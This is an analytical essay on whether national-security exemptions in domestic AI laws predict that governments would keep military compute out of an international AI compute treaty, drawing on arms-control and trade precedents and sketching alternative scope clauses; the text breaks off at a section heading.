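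Officials may search another country's civil aircraft when it lands or departs, and inspect its documents, but they have no such right over military aircraft. The Convention still places some duties on governments that fly them. A state aircraft needs special authorisation to enter another country's airspace, and governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. Under Article 9, a state may also close parts of its airspace for military necessity, but it has to describe the closed areas to the other parties and to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which reveals roughly where something sensitive is.

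#### Nuclear material in military use

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires its other parties to renounce them. Those parties accept IAEA safeguards, a system of material accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material in peaceful activities. The treaty bars them from having nuclear explosives but does not ban other military uses of nuclear material, such as fueling submarine reactors.

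The exemption exists because the NPT does not prohibit non-explosive military uses of nuclear material. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, a note by the IAEA's director general therefore provided for material to leave safeguards for use in non-peaceful activities. The committee that negotiated the standard safeguards agreement worked from this note and wrote the exemption into paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the document that sets out what each agreement should contain.

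The IAEA text makes leaving safeguards a procedure. Suppose a state wants to put enriched uranium in a submarine:

1. The state informs the IAEA of the activity. It confirms that it has not already promised to use this uranium only for peaceful purposes, and that the uranium will not go into a weapon.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
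3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
4. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA's agreement covers only timing, procedure and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. Inspectors would not see the submarine, but they would know how many kilograms of uranium had been removed from safeguards. But they might be unable to check that uranium for years, and some submarine fuel is enriched enough for a bomb. No state had used the procedure by 2023, so nobody knows how well it would work.

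Paragraph 14 is not much of a test of domestic law, because most of the states it covers had no military reactors to exempt.

#### The American exclusion

As one of the five nuclear-weapon states, the United States did not have to accept safeguards. President Johnson offered them in December 1967, and the offer helped win over West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries that feared inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement with the IAEA excludes facilities associated with activities of "direct national security significance". The United States draws up a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses from it. The United States can remove a facility from the list, and in exceptional circumstances it can do so without advance notice.

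This exclusion resembles the domestic rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which the Defense Department needs no civilian licence for its reactors. The IAEA also inspected few of the facilities that were not excluded. According to the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a page by the civilian nuclear regulator last reviewed in December 2020, more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities had been placed on the list since the agreement took effect, and the IAEA had inspected twelve since 1980.

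In the 1990s, the IAEA wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, after failing to detect Iraq's weapons programme. The American version, signed in 1998, kept the national-security exclusion. The Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol* reports that the United States has "sole discretion" over when the exclusion applies, which makes it self-judging. At a Senate hearing in January 2004, Mark Esper of the Pentagon said the exclusion allowed the government to deny inspectors access "anytime, anyplace". Susan Burk of the State Department argued that the inspections were still worth having because they showed American support for the system.

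The protocol lets a president withhold any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Congress then made this mandatory through a 2006 statute in the U.S. Code (2006), which bars such sites from being declared or inspected under the protocol. The statute also requires government staff to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times and the president to assess at least every five years whether secrets at the inspected sites remain protected.

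The United States was volunteering for inspections to encourage others, and the agreement gave it no access to Soviet weapons plants in return. The agreement is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the view that states carry their domestic exemptions into treaties.

#### Military emissions

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse-gas emissions of industrialised countries. Its military exemption was only partial, although people often say that it exempted the military. A decision that governments adopted alongside the protocol excluded emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter from national totals. Emissions from fuel for international flights and voyages, including military ones, also stayed out of the totals. Countries had to report both separately. Fuel that armies burned at domestic bases counted towards national totals.

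American domestic law exempts federal sources of pollution only when the president chooses to exempt them. The Clean Air Act makes federal facilities follow the same pollution rules as everyone else, but the president may exempt a source in the "paramount interest of the United States" and may exempt military aircraft, vehicles and weapons as a class. Domestic law was therefore a fairly good guide to the treaty's partial exemption. Congress wanted a broader exemption, and in October 1998 it provided that the Protocol could not restrict the armed forces' training, operations or equipment, although the Senate had not approved the Protocol and never did.

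Expert teams reviewed each country's emissions inventory. The reporting rules let governments combine figures to protect military information, so reviewers might see a total that included an air force's fuel but be unable to separate it out.

### Treaties that reached military sites

#### START and New START

The United States signed START with the Soviet Union in 1991 and New START with Russia in 2010. Both treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons, which are military hardware, so an exemption for the armed forces would have left nothing to limit.

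*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that the two countries reported the number, types and locations of their treaty-limited weapons to each other, then checked the reports with satellites and visits. Someone going by American domestic law would have expected the opposite, because the Atomic Energy Act exempts the Defense Department from licensing and makes the design of nuclear weapons secret.

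Under START, each side could make routine visits and short-notice inspections of suspect activities, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). At certain facilities, the other side's inspectors kept watch around the clock and could examine any vehicle or container large enough to hold an item limited by the treaty. New START dropped the permanent watch at missile factories and relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust explain the change.

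The permanent watch came from the INF Treaty of 1987, an earlier treaty on shorter-range missiles. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes thirty American inspectors who lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah owned by Hercules, a private company. The treaty thus subjected a private contractor to foreign inspection, which is more than the EU's AI Act requires of a contractor doing defence work.

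New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one deployed missile and count the warheads on it, while the host kept each warhead under a cover. This let inspectors check whether the declaration was accurate without seeing the warheads' design.

Inspectors' access depended on politics as well as on the treaty's text. Even though New START covered military hardware, it let a party temporarily exempt facilities from inspection in exceptional cases. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 by applying this provision to every site that inspectors were entitled to visit. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

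#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 parties and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The Chemical Weapons Convention also departs from the domestic pattern of exempting national security. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main American law on industrial chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency must waive any requirement if the president finds this necessary for national defence. The Convention has no such waiver. Governments had to declare their chemical weapons and let inspectors verify their destruction. The United States therefore admitted inspectors to Army sites until the destruction ended in July 2023.

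The Convention does permit military uses of chemicals that do not depend on their toxicity, such as burning them as rocket fuel, but the sites where this happens are still open to inspection. An inspector may visit a rocket-fuel store to check that it contains nothing else.

Any party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, these inspections can cover any facility, declared or undeclared. The accused state has no veto, but the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive if it votes to do so by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

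### Managed access step by step

A military site may hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Convention's managed access procedure lets the host shield sensitive items, but the host must still show that it complies. The procedure appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

Suppose a government suspects that another country's army laboratory is making nerve agent. The laboratory is in fact building a secret radar, and the country has never declared the laboratory to the OPCW.

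1. **Request.** The accusing government identifies the site, the rule it thinks the host has broken and the grounds for its suspicion. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border or airport.
2. **Perimeter.** The host accepts the boundary in the request or proposes another within 24 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. The alternative must contain the whole of the requested area. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's boundary stands, but the inspectors keep their right of access to the area inside the original one.
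3. **Watching the exits.** Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors then take over with logs, photographs and video. They can inspect departing vehicles, with some shielding, but not people or private cars. They can also take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter.
4. **Briefing.** The host provides a map and points out what it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the accusation, here the radar. The inspectors draw up a plan of the areas they want to enter.
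5. **Entry.** The host must grant access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The two sides negotiate how far inspectors may go in each place.
6. **Shielding.** The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, have the inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random, or in exceptional cases admit a single inspector. The army covers its radar, and one inspector wipes a bench and tests the wipe only for nerve agents and their traces.
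7. **Other proof.** For everything it has covered or closed, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that the item has nothing to do with the accusation. It could lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.
8. **Report.** The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The report assesses how much access and cooperation the host gave, so a host that covered too much will find that on record.

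Under this procedure, the host can cite national security to change how inspectors examine a site. The annex gives the host a right to take measures necessary to protect national security but bars it from using that right to conceal a violation. Under an exemption, by contrast, the host does not have to prove anything about a site once it qualifies.

The procedure allows four and a half days to pass between the inspectors' arrival and their entry, which is enough time to clean a laboratory, though perhaps not to remove every trace. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not request them when the suspect has a great power as its patron. The Convention is therefore strong evidence that governments will agree to inspections of military sites, but much weaker evidence that they will tolerate a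 surprise visit to a secret one.

### How Congress restored an exemption

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and implemented it through the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. Section 307 of the act allows the president to refuse an inspection anywhere in the country after deciding that it could endanger national security.

The wording covers "any facility", including a private one, and a possible threat is enough. The president alone decides whether there may be one. The only restraint is an opening phrase about consistency with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons. A domestic law thus created a self-judging exemption that the negotiators had left out of the treaty.

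The Act also bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The annex allows for constitutional limits on searches, so the warrant rule is easier to reconcile with the Convention than section 307 is.

Before the bill passed, Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* accused Congress of tinkering with the Convention to give American facilities a break. The Congressional Research Service (2002) later reported that the Convention's supporters believed blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of the Convention's basic premises, and that the Convention would weaken if other countries copied the provision.

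The annex says that the host "shall provide access". It also recognises a right to protect national security, which a defender of section 307 could cite, but that right is part of managed access and governs how a host admits inspectors. A president who refused entry altogether would be acting lawfully at home but, on the better reading, breaking the Convention, because a state cannot ordinarily use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. No president has had to make that choice, because there has never been a challenge inspection. The U.S. Code's *National security exception* (1998) shows that the power to refuse was still in force in January 2026.

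One provision of the Act suggests the opposite. It requires an FBI agent to accompany every OPCW visit but bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace-safety regulator from doing so. Congress evidently objected less to foreign chemical inspectors in American plants than to domestic regulators accompanying them. A government's refusal to admit a domestic regulator therefore does not reliably predict whether it would admit a foreign inspector with a narrower task.

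Section 307 also affects how to read the older cases. A treaty's scope clause does not fully determine its reach, because a legislature can narrow it afterwards. Congress narrowed chemical inspections in 1998 and nuclear inspections in 2006. The nuclear agreements already excluded defence sites, and the 2006 statute made that exclusion compulsory. For chemical weapons, domestic law was a poor guide to the terms diplomats would sign, but a better guide to how Congress would later narrow them.

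### The security exception in trade law

Article XXI of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a state depart from the treaty's rules for security reasons, and it applies to every trade measure. A 1940 American statute already let the president restrict exports in the interest of national defence, so here too the treaty matched domestic law.

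Article XXI(b) allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or is taken in war or another emergency in international relations. For decades governments disagreed about whether the words "it considers" left the whole decision to the state invoking the exception.

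A World Trade Organization panel gave the first ruling in April 2019. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its claim of national security, and the United States, as a third party, also argued that such claims were not open to review. The panel disagreed and divided the question:

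- The panel decides for itself whether an emergency exists and whether the state acted during it.
- The state defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith.
- The state judges what is necessary, provided that its measures have at least a plausible connection to those interests.

Russia won the case because relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency, but the ruling showed that a clause with self-judging words can still leave something for outsiders to review. In December 2022 other panels used similar reasoning to find that US tariffs on steel and aluminium did not respond to an emergency of this kind. A right of review is worth less when the losing state can ignore the result, as the United States did when it rejected the findings and appealed to a tribunal that no longer had any judges because Washington had blocked their appointment.

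Article XXI(a) is the more worrying part for any treaty that depends on declarations. It lets a state withhold information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests, and it has no list of circumstances like the one the 2019 panel used to limit Russia's discretion. Trade rules can still work when some information is missing, because customs officers see the goods, but a system of declared stocks could not work with many such refusals.

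### Domestic law against the treaty's object

The cases can now be set side by side. "Object" means what the treaty is mainly for.

| Treaty | Object | American domestic rule | Treaty rule for the armed forces | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention | Regulate civil aviation | Government aircraft outside civil certification | Outside, by use | Civil aircraft; location of closed airspace |
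| NPT safeguards, paragraph 14 | Keep peaceful nuclear material out of weapons | Not comparable: covers other states | Non-explosive uses may leave safeguards | Quantity and composition of the material that left |
| US–IAEA agreements | Encourage others to accept safeguards | Defence reactors need no civilian licence | Outside, at American discretion | Selected civilian facilities |
| Kyoto Protocol | Cap national emissions | President may exempt military sources | Partly outside | Inventories, with some military data merged |
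| GATT | Regulate trade | President may restrict exports for defence | Security exception with limited review | No inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban a weapon | President may waive chemical rules for defence | Inside | Declared stocks; any site on challenge, with shielding |
| START and New START | Limit weapons | Defence reactors need no civilian licence; weapon designs secret | Inside | Missiles, bombers and bases; covered warheads under New START |

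Domestic law correctly predicts four of the six cases that allow a comparison, if Kyoto's partial exemption counts as a success. But as the third column shows, American law exempted the armed forces, or let the president do so, every time, so it cannot explain why some treaties covered military sites and others did not. The nuclear cases show this most clearly. The Atomic Energy Act was in force throughout, yet the United States withheld its defence sites from the IAEA and opened its missile bases to inspectors from Moscow.

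The treaty's object is a better candidate explanation for whether a treaty covers the armed forces. Both treaties that covered them banned or limited weapons, while the agreements on aviation, trade and emissions regulated mainly civilian activity. The NPT fits less well because it is a weapons treaty whose safeguards leave out some military uses. If both sets of safeguards are classified by the NPT's purpose, they are counterexamples, and the explanation is right in five cases out of seven, hardly better than domestic law.

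A more exact version is that inspection reaches as far as the prohibition does, which fits the nuclear cases better. The NPT did not forbid submarine reactors, so safeguards could stop short of them, and it did not forbid American weapons, so the United States could keep inspectors out of its weapons plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans nerve agents for everyone, including armies, so inspectors had to be able to look for them on army land. If so, inspections under a rule that banned training runs of a certain size for everyone would probably extend to military clusters, while those under a safety code for commercial developers would not.

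This explanation is somewhat circular. A treaty that limits missiles must cover the people who have missiles, but governments choose what a treaty limits, and they may choose something civilian because they do not want inspectors on their bases. In that case, what the treaty limits predicts its scope clause but does not explain it.

A treaty can also cover military activity without guaranteeing inspectors access to it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a weapon and applies to armies, yet it has no formal inspection process, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that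 year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

Daley offers a different explanation for such failures, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Access is hardest to agree on where permitted and forbidden activities share a site, because an inspector who checks one also learns about the other. A missile silo has one purpose and is visible from space, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places large AI clusters between the two, because they are as conspicuous as industrial plants but the same chips may serve a commercial laboratory and an intelligence agency. If Daley is right, a treaty on compute is harder to negotiate than one on missiles, even for governments that want a deal.

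Reciprocity could also explain much of the pattern. START and the Chemical Weapons Convention let each party see into its rivals' armed forces, while the Chicago Convention and the American offer to the IAEA did not. The agreements that gave reciprocal access were also the ones that dealt with weapons, so these cases cannot show whether defence ministries admitted inspectors because of the reciprocity or because of the subject matter.

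These seven well-known treaties are a small sample, and they were picked partly because their outcomes differ, so a count of successes and failures is close to meaningless as a statistic. Three of them concern nuclear technology, and the domestic column covers only one country, which has unusually large armed forces. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 33 arms-control treaties with 99 compliance mechanisms, but even that leaves out aviation, trade and climate. The seven cases also include only treaties that governments concluded, which excludes the proposed comprehensive test ban of 1963, because the two sides never agreed on inspections.

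## How much a domestic clause proves

A national-security exemption in a domestic AI law is weak evidence that a government would keep treaty inspectors away from its military compute. It is some evidence because the agencies that benefit from the exemption would have a say in any treaty. But nearly every state that regulates AI has such an exemption, very likely including most of those that would agree to monitoring on the right terms.

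### Reasons to expect the same exemption in a treaty

Security agencies protected by a domestic exemption could probably block a treaty that lifted it. In China, only the Central Military Commission could order the army to open its computing clusters. In South Korea, two digital-rights groups say the intelligence service asked for the exemption.

It is harder to show that the ministries that draft these clauses would also negotiate the treaty. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side at the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not its arms-control department. The current dialogue grew out of trade talks led by the US Treasury, which has few staff for AI and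 little history with it. Treasury officials have no classified clusters to protect, so they might offer more than the Pentagon would like, but they could not open up a Pentagon data centre without the Pentagon's cooperation or an order from the president.

Some governments also made political sacrifices for their exemptions. France told other member states that the EU's exclusion had to survive "at all costs", and a clause that a government fought for is better evidence of its wishes than one that a legislature borrowed from a neighbour. But France's sacrifices won it freedom from a regulator in Brussels, so they do not show what it would want in return for opening a cluster to inspectors.

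The Council of Europe's AI convention is the best example of a domestic exemption reappearing in a treaty. But many of the same governments were negotiating the convention and the AI Act at the same time, so the two texts are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Competence and exchange

Some exemptions reflect the limits of a legislature's powers more than a government's preferences. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union reserves national security to the member states, so the EU had to leave at least some security work out of the AI Act, whatever its members thought of inspections. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French-language study, also justifies the exclusion on the ground that autonomous weapons need international rather than regional regulation. On that view, the clause leaves the subject open for a treaty. But the study also says that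 the Council wanted to preserve the EU's strategic autonomy, which is a policy aim, not a limit on its powers. The clause's wording cannot show which motive mattered more.

The competence argument does not apply to South Korea or Vietnam. Their national legislatures can make rules for their own armies, and they chose to include the exemption.

A better reason for doubt is that a domestic law binds only the state that makes it, while a treaty also binds its rivals. Harack and colleagues note that states often refuse to limit themselves unless others accept the same limits. They compare the problem to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. Cooperation can last only if each player can detect cheating and respond to it. A defence ministry that gave a domestic regulator a list of its chips would get nothing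 in return, but under a treaty it could get a count of a rival's chips.

Onni Aarne and James Petrie apply similar reasoning to military hardware in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A device that only reports a system's activity cannot enforce its owner's promise, because the owner can stop the reports at any time. The arrangement could still last if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other withdraws. Their example is drones, but the same would apply to two states that monitored each other's data centres.

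Exchanging information under a treaty also carries a risk that domestic disclosure does not. If a domestic regulator learns where a secret cluster is, the cluster is in danger only if the information leaks, but a rival's inspector would report the location to a foreign military. A treaty therefore makes openness both riskier and more beneficial, and a domestic exemption does not show how a government would weigh the added risk against the added benefit.

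### A sign that nearly every state shows

Schwab and colleagues found exemptions comparable to the EU's across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Because these exemptions are so common, they do little to distinguish willing states from unwilling ones.

Suppose that 20% of 1,000 states would accept monitoring of their own compute, and that 90% of these willing states have a domestic exemption, compared with 98% of the others. Suppose too that 40% of the willing states let someone outside the responsible agency review classified AI systems, compared with 10% of the unwilling ones. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

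| Group | Willing | Unwilling | Share willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| With an exemption | 180 | 784 | 19% |
| Without an exemption | 20 | 16 | 56% |
| With outside review | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Without outside review | 120 | 720 | 14% |

An analyst who knew nothing about a state would put the chance that it is willing at 20%. Learning that the state has an exemption would lower the estimate only to about 19% (180 divided by 964), while learning that it has outside review would raise it to 50%.

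The difference comes from the ratio of each feature's frequency in willing states to its frequency in unwilling ones. Willing states are 0.92 times as likely as unwilling ones to have an exemption (90% divided by 98%), so an exemption hardly changes the odds of willingness, which start at 1 to 4. Willing states are four times as likely to have outside review, which raises the odds to 1 to 1. If a state had both features, and they were otherwise unrelated, the estimate would be about 48%, compared with 50% for review alone.

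The argument from exchange supports a high figure, because a government that would open its clusters in return for access to a rival's has no reason to open them to its own regulator for nothing. Someone who regards exemptions as a fixed limit could still object that 90% is too high, since a government that is ready for inspectors has less reason to exempt itself at home. If only half of the willing states had an exemption, seeing one would lower the estimate substantially, to 11%.

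In the row for states without an exemption, a missing clause is a hopeful sign only where an AI law would otherwise impose real duties on the army. That is not the case in Japan or the United Kingdom.

The calculation also treats willingness as fixed, although a government might let its chips be counted but refuse resident inspectors, or admit a neutral agency's staff but not a rival's. Forecasters should therefore estimate willingness separately for each measure. Because a compute treaty would depend mainly on two countries, an average over all states is only a rough starting point for either of them.

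### Signs that vary between states

Several other features could do more than the exemption itself to separate willing governments from unwilling ones:

- How far the exemption goes beyond what the legislature's powers required. The AI Act excludes private contractors as well as the state's own security work, and Canada's lapsed bill left out every federal institution, including those with no security role. Brazil's bill exempts only defence. Breadth suggests a wish for secrecy, though drafters sometimes choose broad words to avoid arguing about a boundary.
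- Who decides whether the exemption applies. In Britain, a tribunal can quash a minister's national-security certificate under data-protection law, so British agencies have already worked under a check of this kind. The United States kept "sole discretion" over the national-security exclusion in its agreement with the IAEA, and would probably ask for similar words again.
- Whether anyone outside the agency reviews the exempt work. Schwab and colleagues left defence rules out of their study partly because governments often do not publish them, and an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. A visible reviewer is therefore stronger evidence of willingness than the apparent lack of one is of refusal. Even a visible reviewer can mislead, since a government might argue that foreign inspectors are unnecessary because its own citizens already do the job.
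- How the government treats monitoring devices on its own chips, and where it puts the chips. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the Pentagon's response to location checks on its overseas servers will be informative. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, because inspectors who come to check the chips might learn other secrets. They consider this feasible within one to two years. A government that follows the advice makes later inspections easier, whatever its reasons.
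- What its delegates propose in talks on verification, and who the delegates are. Asia Society thinks each government's choice of which office runs the dialogue will show how it understands the problem. It considers the State Department's arms-control bureau the natural home for any arms-control part of the talks. An offer of access means more than a refusal, since a government may refuse early simply to get a better price.

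The last two signs are probably the most useful, because they concern compute directly and because a government gives something up when it agrees to a device or offers access. They also have the least evidence so far. A clause's wording is easy to look up, but its connection to a treaty on chips is indirect.

### What researchers and officials have said

Harack and colleagues call verification "dramatically harder" for military and intelligence uses of AI than for other uses, because an inspector must confirm compliance without learning anything unrelated, and very few methods allow that. Still, they think fear for national security may lead governments to negotiate, as it did with nuclear weapons in the Cold War.

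Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more doubtful about the timing. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but give their own views. They argue that the time for arms control "may not be now" because governments are still working out what they want from military AI, and that measures to build confidence through openness could come first. They also point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty on how military AI behaves, but a weaker one to a treaty on compute.

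The fear of exposing secrets also affects joint research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list such exposure among the main risks of working with a rival, yet conclude that verification methods are among the subjects best suited to joint work. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed state could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Defence ministries accepted foreign observation partly because they had this control over the equipment, and a similar right to examine or supply monitoring devices might make a compute treaty easier for them to accept. Shih and colleagues caution that finding arrangements acceptable to both China and the United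 States will take further work with public authorities, so their paper does not show that either government has agreed to any.

Other forecasts concern speed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections of data centres as a long-term goal and would limit them to the largest clusters. It notes that the IAEA agreed its model text for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the history of arms control is an inadequate model for AI. It quotes Anthropic, which accepts that a pause would require each participant to verify that the others had stopped, and warns that earlier regimes took decades to build and "We don't have that long."

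Those delays are a reason to start early, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Asia Society expects the dialogue's first year or two to produce something looser than an arms-control treaty, with expert exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. The dialogue would begin with risks both governments already recognise, such as the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology, and none of these steps requires access to a military cluster.

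Officials have been much less specific. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Xi Jinping's 2026 call for a "consensus-based global governance framework" and for "technological monitoring" of AI. Xi's stated aims were to prevent abuse and loss of control, and the quoted remarks do not mention the Chinese army or foreign inspectors. According to Lonergan, China's account of the September summit added that "AI must be kept under human control", which also states a principle without offering access.

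US Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. That makes a cap on American training runs look unlikely for now, but his position doesn't rule out an exchange of chip counts, which would limit neither side's progress. Neither government has said publicly what it would want in return for opening a military data centre.

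## Drafting the scope clause of a compute treaty

The United States and China have not stated their terms, so a drafter has to prepare more than one scope clause. The treaty could exclude military compute, cover all compute above a threshold, require parties to declare military sites but limit what inspectors can see there, exempt a fixed quantity of compute for each party, or leave military compute to a separate protocol. The clauses in italics are invented, and a real treaty could combine several of them.

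### Excluding military compute

*This treaty does not apply to clusters that a party uses exclusively for military or intelligence work. Every quarter, each party shall report the total computing power it has withdrawn from the treaty under this article.*

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a scheme limited to civilian AI, in which an international organisation would certify states, not companies, for meeting minimum standards of AI oversight. Other states would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries specialised chips. The civilian limit suits a scheme that works through trade, since military AI seldom ends up in exported goods.

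This clause would be the easiest to sign, and it would still leave most AI compute under the treaty. But even 70,000 exempt H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 41 days, so a ceiling on training runs would bind companies but not the government. A certification scheme can still work with that exemption because its purpose is to improve regulation, but a ban on large training runs probably could not last, because each side would suspect the other's army of ignoring it.

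The quarterly report on exempt chips is based on the nuclear safeguards rule that a state moving uranium into military use must tell the IAEA how much. The first sign of abuse would be a jump in the reported total, particularly after the treaty lowered a ceiling. If a government under-reported, the chips on the civilian register plus those reported as withdrawn would add up to fewer than manufacturers had sold into the country. Neither sign would show what the exempt chips were being used for.

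### Covering all compute above a threshold

*This treaty applies to every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, whoever owns it and whatever its purpose.*

The MIRI draft uses this rule. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work together over a network, or have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second. A ministry could not escape the rule by splitting linked machines between two buildings.

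Article VII of the draft gives armed forces some relief by letting the treaty's technical body choose its checks according to how likely a site is to run AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Scher and colleagues admit that parties may find the resulting differences unfair. But if the available checks cannot show that a site is free of prohibited work, its owner must switch the chips off.

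The article on training is much stricter. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the technical body's staff must have supervised access to the code and data. Staff log their access, inspectors may not take data away, and these safeguards are meant to protect classified material, among other things. But the article has no separate procedure for military runs. If the US Navy wanted to train a model on sonar recordings using 10²³ FLOP, a Chinese inspector would have to check the code and could refuse permission. Neither country's navy is likely to accept this. A drafter who wants to cover military runs should probably replace prior approval with proof, after the run, that it stayed below the ceiling.

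If another government, such as France, declared a military cluster, the United States and China would both learn its location, because the technical body must pass them everything it receives without filtering it. The draft also permits attacks, as a last resort, on facilities that a state is using to pursue superintelligence. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in declared sites are easier to monitor and disable, so a general would see the register of those sites as a list of targets.

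In return, the clause ends the argument over whether a leased cluster or a general-purpose model counts as civilian.

A state would cheat by hiding machines, and the evidence might be an undeclared building with a data centre's power supply, chips missing from sales records, or an employee who reports a secret run. Scher and colleagues want strong protection for whistleblowers partly because foreign intelligence services may be unable to see inside military facilities. They would also allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access due within 24 hours. But every inspection would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own sites. A drafter could remove the accused state's vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention in effect does.

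### Declaring military sites but limiting what inspectors see

*Each party shall declare the location and computing power of its military clusters in a confidential annex. Inspectors may confirm that the hardware matches the declaration and that no prohibited training run has taken place. They may not examine the data, the models or the purpose of the work.*

Arms control offers a precedent for the annex. START I included a classified agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons. The declaration would still need checking because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

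Harack and colleagues designed their verification methods on the assumption that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to regulate even that work in detail. Openness can make a state less secure, but a check does little harm if it reveals only whether the state complied, and none if it reveals only what a rival's spies already know. On that reasoning, declaring a site with 100,000 chips gives away less than declaring one with 500, because rivals have probably already found the larger site by satellite.

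Shih and colleagues discuss how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. The choice of claim matters greatly for a secret site because checking that "no run on these machines exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP" requires much less disclosure than checking that "these machines do only permitted work". The paper describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. A military site would presumably rely more on the last two, because oversight usually brings people close to the work.

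#### Proving compliance without revealing the work

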